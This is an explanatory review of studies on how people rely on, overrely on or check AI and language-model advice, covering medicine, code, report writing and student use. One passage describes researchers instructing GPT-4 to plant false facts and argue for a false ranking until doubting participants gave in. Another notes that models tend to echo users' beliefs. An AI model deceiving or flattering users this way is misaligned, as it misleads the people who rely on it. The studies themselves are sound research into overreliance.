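Links helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while passages seem to have made doctors more likely to accept wrong answers. The sources may explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues found that their links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. CORA's passages were the ones the model had used when it made the mistake, so they were less likely to reveal it. No experiment has yet paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory sources, the test Chanda and colleagues recommend.

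### Doubt expressed in words

A well-calibrated classifier's confidence score shows how likely its answer is to be right. A language model calculates the probability of the next piece of text, which shows how likely a particular wording is, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Language models can also write phrases such as "I'm not sure", but research cited in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that these phrases were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that the language models of that time systematically failed to express their uncertainty, and warned that people would overrely on wrong answers as a result.

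Kim, Liao and colleagues tested what people do when a model expresses doubt. They asked 404 crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they wanted. Most workers saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and lightly edited them, and four of the eight were right. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong.

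| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No search engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Did their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered about nine percentage points more accurately. If they had become equally sceptical of right and wrong answers, their accuracy would have stayed the same, because the system was right exactly half the time. The additional answers they rejected must have been mostly wrong, and the researchers' further analysis supports this.

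Doubt was expressed at random, so participants couldn't have used it to decide which answers to reject. They probably found out by checking. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests that a few doubtful answers made them warier of the whole system. They also became less willing to use it again. Doubt here worked more like a cognitive forcing step than a confidence score, since it prompted people to check without showing which answers were wrong.

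This may also explain why accuracy rose here but not in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People in that experiment had no better way to find the answer when the model was unsure, whereas Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants could look it up. Nearly all the participants without the search engine looked up the answer, and they were the fastest and most accurate group.

The researchers conclude that the exact wording matters, because only the first-person phrases significantly affected agreement and accuracy compared with answers that expressed no doubt. But when they compared the two kinds of phrase directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. The one clear difference was that first-person doubt made people less willing to use the system. Within the "It's not clear" group, expressing doubt cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a larger drop than in the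 first-person group. On this evidence, a designer has little reason to prefer one wording.

People respond to numbers from a language model in much the same way. Warren and colleagues showed high and low certainty equally often with right and wrong predictions, so the percentage could not help anyone find an error. Participants still used 62.6% of the predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. One screen gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread. If 31% had been a calibrated score for a two-way question, the other answer would have had 69% and the system should have chosen it.

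*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answer: on tokens (words or parts of words), on relations (a coarser unit), and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the model more often overall. Marks on relations or on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but marks on tokens did not. With marks on relations, people also clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information, although they did not agree with the model more often.

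The researchers suspect that people can come to rely on detailed marks of doubt instead of checking for themselves, because they assume the system has already found the weak points. The vague phrases that Kim, Liao and colleagues tested seem to have led people to check more. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. In both, though, expressing doubt changed how much people checked, and designers can't assume whether it will increase or reduce checking.

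### Watching the tool make mistakes

Experiments on algorithm aversion found that people are less likely to choose a model after seeing it make errors. Language models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, so Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*).

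In one experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid the price and tried the task. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

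| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool keeps its success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| Three | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| Five | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted, but they adjusted too little. The value of a try (last column), calculated as the success rate times 50 cents, fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the average bid fell by six cents. People also bid furthest below the value when the tool was most reliable, which looks like underreliance. Part of the gap may have other causes, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could, and some people dislike paying for an uncertain reward.

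Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25). They did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, and a further analysis found an effect on bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The researchers suggest that reliance depends on whether people can see a pattern in the errors. People rely easily on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. The pattern in this experiment was easy to spot because all the failures were at one end of the scale. Errors without a pattern might reduce reliance more, but nobody has tested that with this method.

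### Fewer errors to correct

Most of these experiments used a system that was wrong half the time, because researchers need errors to study how people handle them. In Bansal and colleagues' law school experiment, the model scored 65%, about the same as the participants. Newer models do much better on many questions of this kind. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer the newest model, answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly without help from CORA.

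A person improves on the model only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil. If a is the model's accuracy, the condition is:

share of right answers spoiled < share of errors corrected × (1 − a) / a

The table shows what this allows a person who corrects half of the model's errors, which is more than most participants managed.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors per 100 questions | Share of right answers a person can spoil before doing worse than the model |
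| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues' law school model | 65% | 35 | 27% |
| CORA in the physician experiment | 87.5% | 12.5 | 7% |
| GPT-5 on dermatology questions | 92.7% | 7.3 | 4% |

In the CORA experiment, physicians ended up right on about 34% of the cases the model got wrong, and wrong on about 10% of the cases it got right. To match the model's accuracy at that rate of correction, they could have been wrong on only about 5% of the cases it got right. If the model had been right 65% of the time, that limit would have been 18%, and physicians with the same two rates would have been clearly more accurate than the model.

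The errors that better models still make may also be harder for people to correct. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' own first answers were right in only 48 of 92 cases. If that share stayed the same with GPT-5, a physician who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would add fewer than four points to GPT-5's score.

The best screen also depends on the model's accuracy. With Theta right half the time, people in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw only sources and 47.7% when they saw only explanations. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, explanations would do better, at 72.1% compared with 69.2%, because the extra agreement they produce would usually be with a right answer. The order reverses at about 75% accuracy. People might well behave differently with a better model, but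 the forcing steps in the meal task raised the same problem.

Averages like these count all errors equally, but a doctor may care more about one wrong diagnosis than about several small gains. High scores on multiple-choice questions also make the remaining errors seem rarer than they are. On open-ended questions drawn from dermatology case reports that appeared after its training, GPT-5 was right 77.1% of the time alone and 80.5% with CORA's passages. The two sets of questions differ in format, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a physician would still need to correct the model on about one case in five.

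## Studies of writing, coding and long conversations with generative systems

The dermatologists who used CORA and the people who asked Theta about Brazil were answering questions with one right answer. People also use language models for work that has no single right answer. They ask for a report or a piece of code, change parts of it and perhaps ask again.

Suppose a city employee asks a language model for a report on the bus service. One of the draft's 40 sentences says ridership rose 12% last year, but city records show 2%. The employee edits the draft and sends it to the council with the 12% figure still in it. The employee has followed wrong advice, but the older measures of reliance can't easily capture this because they depend on assumptions that don't hold for a drafted report.

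### Where the older design fails

Classification decision aids chose from a fixed set of labels. There were often just two, so a person who rejected one was left with the other. An employee who rejects a figure of 12% in generated text still doesn't know the correct figure.

Each case in the older experiments also had one known right answer. The ridership figure has one, but the report as a whole doesn't, since two good reports could focus on different facts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that even a choice between two options is harder to score when a language model gives the advice. The model may give arguments for both options, and a person may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. It is unclear whether that person relied on the model.

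The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR all require the person to give a first answer before seeing the system's. The employee had no draft before asking for one. Researchers could require one, but that would change the task, because the employee wanted to avoid writing a draft.

The older measures also treat acceptance as all or nothing. One alternative is to count how many of the model's sentences the person kept. For example, two employees, Ana and Ben, might receive the same draft, which contains a wrong ridership figure. Ana checks the figure, corrects it and changes nothing else. Ben rewrites 30 other sentences in his own words and never checks the figure. By this count, Ana relied on the model more than Ben did, although he left the error in.

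| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences kept unchanged | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| False figure in the final report | No | Yes |

By the sentence count, Ana relied on the model almost completely and Ben only a little, but only Ben overrelied. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring the edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into another) and comparing meaning sentence by sentence. An edit distance over the whole text would rank Ana and Ben in the same order as the sentence count. Researchers need to know which parts of the draft are wrong before they can tell good edits from irrelevant ones.

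In the older experiments, each decision involved one exchange. With a generative system, the employee may ask for a draft, then a shorter version, then a paragraph on funding. If that paragraph includes the argument that the buses need no new money because ridership is rising, the false 12% figure has shaped a conclusion that contains no number. Correcting the figure later would leave the conclusion in place.

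Finally, the older systems did not adapt to the user, so everyone who saw a label for a given hotel review saw the same one. With a language model, an employee who asks for a draft showing how well the buses are doing may get a different one from an employee who asks for problems, and the model may drop or defend the 12% when someone questions it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with their users' existing beliefs. The advice then comes partly from the person who is supposed to judge it, and researchers can't show everyone the same advice without removing this adaptation.

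### Marking doubtful parts of generated code

Programming is easier to study than report writing because researchers can test whether the code works. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used such tests in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* to study whether highlights help programmers find errors in generated code. Helena Vasconcelos also led the maze experiments on the effort of checking.

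The researchers gave 30 programmers three short exercises, each with a faulty solution that OpenAI's Codex model had generated in 2022. One solution was supposed to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Its logic was sound, but it included invalid Python syntax and gave the function the wrong name. Another converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. In both cases, the sensible response was to keep most of the code and repair the rest.

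The study compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens that the model had been least likely to generate, though these may be correct. In one example, it highlighted a function name, while the bug was a "1" that should have been "-1". The other kind marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change.

With the second kind of highlighting, people finished faster, made more targeted edits and found the highlights more useful. The first kind was no better than plain code on a variety of measures. Participants preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting, and asked for explanations of why a token was uncertain.

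The successful highlights were based on other programmers' corrections to the same solutions, which a commercial tool would not have. Nine programmers made these corrections, six per solution, and the researchers set each token's probability of being edited to the share of those six who changed it. The result therefore shows that good highlights would help, but not that anyone can produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on records of how programmers edit suggestions.

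The finding that generation probabilities had no detectable benefit may be more useful to designers, because language models already produce these numbers and they are the easiest to display. But with 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

### Counting the errors people leave in

Researchers can plant errors in a model's answers and count how many remain in a summary or travel plan, which can't be checked by running a test. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* with 77 people from two universities. Each participant had 15 minutes per task and worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give false information.

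In one task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article. The model changed 11 details, for example writing that sneezing flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates". In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the model supplied up to 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices. Participants could use a search engine. For both tasks, the score was:

overreliance = false details in the participant's final text / false details planted

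This is close to checking whether the 12% reached the council, and it doesn't require a first answer. However, it gives better scores to people who ask for less. A participant who never asked about museums couldn't repeat a false museum price, but the formula still counts that price as an error avoided.

In the third task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the model and once without it. Researchers compared the two scores, using the unaided ranking in place of a first answer. They then rescaled the differences from 0 for the participant the model harmed least to 1 for the one it harmed most, so someone who scored 0 may still have followed bad advice.

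Liu and colleagues wanted to detect overreliance while people were still working. They used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They then cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used an algorithm to group similar windows, and looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance scores.

| Task | Behaviour linked to high overreliance | Behaviour linked to low overreliance |
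| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip planning | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes followed by editing |
| Article summary | Rapid scrolling, then one long paste | Small edits at particular places in the text |
| Survival ranking | Returning to the model for each item | Reading the model's answer, then ranking alone |

In the summary and trip tasks, participants with low scores also tended to read the task carefully before doing anything else. No high-scoring group showed this tendency.

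The link with copying partly results from the measure itself, since pasting the model's text also pastes its errors. The researchers told participants to use the model and set a time limit that would make them need it, so frequent copying may have been a reasonable way to finish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could explain some of the behaviour and that they have too little data to predict who will overrely. Their patterns are best treated as hypotheses to test in a larger study.

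Nine people in the ranking task had doubts, paused, and typed follow-up questions to the model such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but in the end accepted its ranking. One wrote, "Then, I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." The researchers had told the model to defend its false ranking, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary model would defend one. But it fits the earlier finding that questioning ChatGPT further rarely changed people's answers.

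### Conversations without a first answer

Other researchers have studied conversations in which nobody planted errors. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT during course quizzes in the autumn of 2023. Students who are still learning may have no answer before they ask, so instead of a first answer the researchers used four yes-or-no questions: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right.

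The older experiments didn't need to ask whether a reply was relevant, because a label always answered the question. A chatbot can give a correct reply that doesn't help, sometimes because the student asked badly. But if students don't record an answer before using ChatGPT, one who already knew the solution and one who learned it from ChatGPT are both coded as "appropriate reliance". Schemmer and colleagues had introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to separate such cases.

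Zheng and colleagues report that reliance was low overall and that many students could not use ChatGPT effectively. Students who started badly often kept the same approach in later conversations. Most had little experience with the tool in 2023, so this finding is a poor guide to how much students rely on it now.

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026) coded both how students asked for help and how they used the reply. Each student spent 20 minutes building a to-do list application with help from a chatbot. The researchers divided the conversations into segments, each about one concept, and gave each segment two codes.

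| | Asking for help | Using the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Requests finished code | Pastes the code |
| Active | Asks about a specific error or function | Adapts the code or asks for clarification |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example | Writes new code based on the reply |

In 44% of 427 segments from 79 students, the students were passive both in asking the chatbot and in using its reply. They relied on it in much the same way for concepts they already knew as for concepts they didn't. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have saved effort on familiar material and practised the rest. Students who asked more actively also tended to use the reply more actively, but the association was weak (0.092 on a scale from −1 to 1).

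Students who often asked specific questions and then pasted the answers scored lower on the final test, while those who often requested code but then wrote their own scored higher. Only these two of the nine combinations had a significant association with the score, and nine independent tests would have about a 37% chance of at least one false positive if no association were real. The data also exclude 11 conversations in which students had pasted code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot, so some of the heaviest users of AI may be missing.

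The coding takes judgement. In the last round, the three researchers agreed on 83.6% of codes for asking and 71.6% of codes for using the reply. If disagreements on the two kinds of code were independent, the researchers would have agreed on both for about 60% of segments. None of the codes records whether the chatbot was right. Jin and colleagues measure how much work students hand over, which matters for learning, but a student who pastes correct code has not overrelied in the older sense of accepting wrong output.

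### What workers report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who do knowledge work, such as writing, analysis or programming, and collected 936 examples of tasks for which participants had used generative AI. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically and whether the tool had made this more or less effortful. The questions were based on a standard list of six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas.

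People who were more confident in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Most of the thinking they described involved checking facts, fitting the output into their own work and steering the tool. They said they checked to improve quality or avoid harm, and skipped checking when they were short of time, saw it as outside their job or didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer.

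These findings are all self-reported, and nobody examined the finished work, so the survey can't show that anyone accepted an error or thought less well than they would have without AI. The correlations also don't show whether confidence leads people to check less. People may have become confident in a tool because it had worked well on that kind of task, in which case checking less would be reasonable.

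Lee and colleagues also distinguish a lack of critical thinking from overreliance. A worker who accepts a correct but mediocre paragraph has not followed wrong advice. Another who leaves a paragraph unchanged may have read it closely and decided that it was good, which a count of edits would not show. If the city employee had checked all 40 sentences and found only one fault, the final report would look the same as if they had barely read the draft.

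### Finished answers or help with reasoning

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, argue that a person who receives a complete recommendation has to reason backwards from it to decide whether it is right, and that this extra work grows with the difficulty of the decision. They recommend what they call process-oriented support, in which the system helps with the hardest steps while the person works towards a solution.

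Their evidence comes mainly from their own earlier work on decision aids. People overrelied on a system's recommendations more as they used it repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over time, and more when decisions were hard. In another study, pilots had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. A display that gathered the relevant information and marked problems at nearby airports led to less overreliance than a recommendation, with similar decision times. Pilots decided faster only when they had both the display and a recommendation, so the argument doesn't rule out recommendations.

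Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants built on a language model. Twenty-one people chose among 31 investment funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old investor. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments into their text.

With the commenting assistant, participants built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and they felt it fit their own thinking better. The recommending assistant took less effort to use and offered more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall. Portfolios have no single right answer, so Reicherts and colleagues used diversification as one sign of quality. The small gain among 21 people is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the commenting assistant would help people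 catch false statements.

Zhang and Reicherts acknowledge that comments can come too late, when people have already settled on a plan. The veterinary radiologists who answered first had the same problem. Zhang and Reicherts suggest offering support while people are still forming their ideas, but don't test which moment is best.

They believe the approach can extend to other knowledge work, including writing and coding, and cite similar results by others. It would suit the bus report if the employee had the records and knew the subject, because the model could comment on an outline or ask where a figure came from. An employee who wanted to save an afternoon would probably still ask the model to write the draft. The pooled gain for creating content was small and uncertain, so there is no strong evidence that the employee and the model would produce a better report by writing it together either.

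People use language models for more than recommending and commenting. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identified 17 roles. In one, the model predicts an outcome as an older decision aid would. In others, it gives a second opinion, argues against a decision, breaks a problem into steps or helps a group reach agreement. Forty-eight of the papers combined at least two roles.

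This variety makes "reliance on a language model" a vague phrase. A person may accept a model's counterargument and so reject its prediction. Some roles also risk underreliance. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, described by Chappidi and colleagues, the model gave guidance without the final answer, and people disregarded its advice disproportionately often.

Chappidi and colleagues also turned several roles into prompts and ran them on 100 radiology reports of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung. They conclude that the choice of role can change the model's output. No doctors used those outputs, so the test provides no evidence about how the roles affect reliance.

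### The case for measuring overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance on language models should be central to the work of developers and researchers. A test of the model alone can't show whether its users will notice its errors. The paper also distinguishes overreliance, a failure in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement. An employee who misses one false figure has overrelied on the system, but it would take a study over months to detect overdependence.

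They propose tracking how much people adopt over a whole conversation, recording whether those people check sources, and judging reliance by its outcome. In their scheme, people overrely if they rely on a model and don't achieve what they wanted. This avoids the need for an answer key, but it can misclassify cases. If the council never notices that the 12% is wrong and approves the budget the employee hoped for, the employee's reliance counts as appropriate. If the council rejects an accurate report for political reasons, this counts as overreliance. To avoid these mistakes, the outcome has to include the report's accuracy, which again requires an answer key.

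To show that overreliance occurs, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025, and counted those that all three labeled as involving overreliance. The number of these incidents rose over the decade, but their share of the total stayed steady. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, and the number of reports depends on how many people use AI and how many report failures. The labels also cover any reliance without adequate checking, which is broader than following wrong advice.

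The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence of widespread harm from overreliance on language models. It attributes this partly to a lack of good measures and warns against waiting for evidence, especially where damage such as lost skills would appear slowly. That is a good reason to develop the measures, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the harm is large. The paper adds that better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because people have more trouble detecting errors when the rest of a model's output is convincing.
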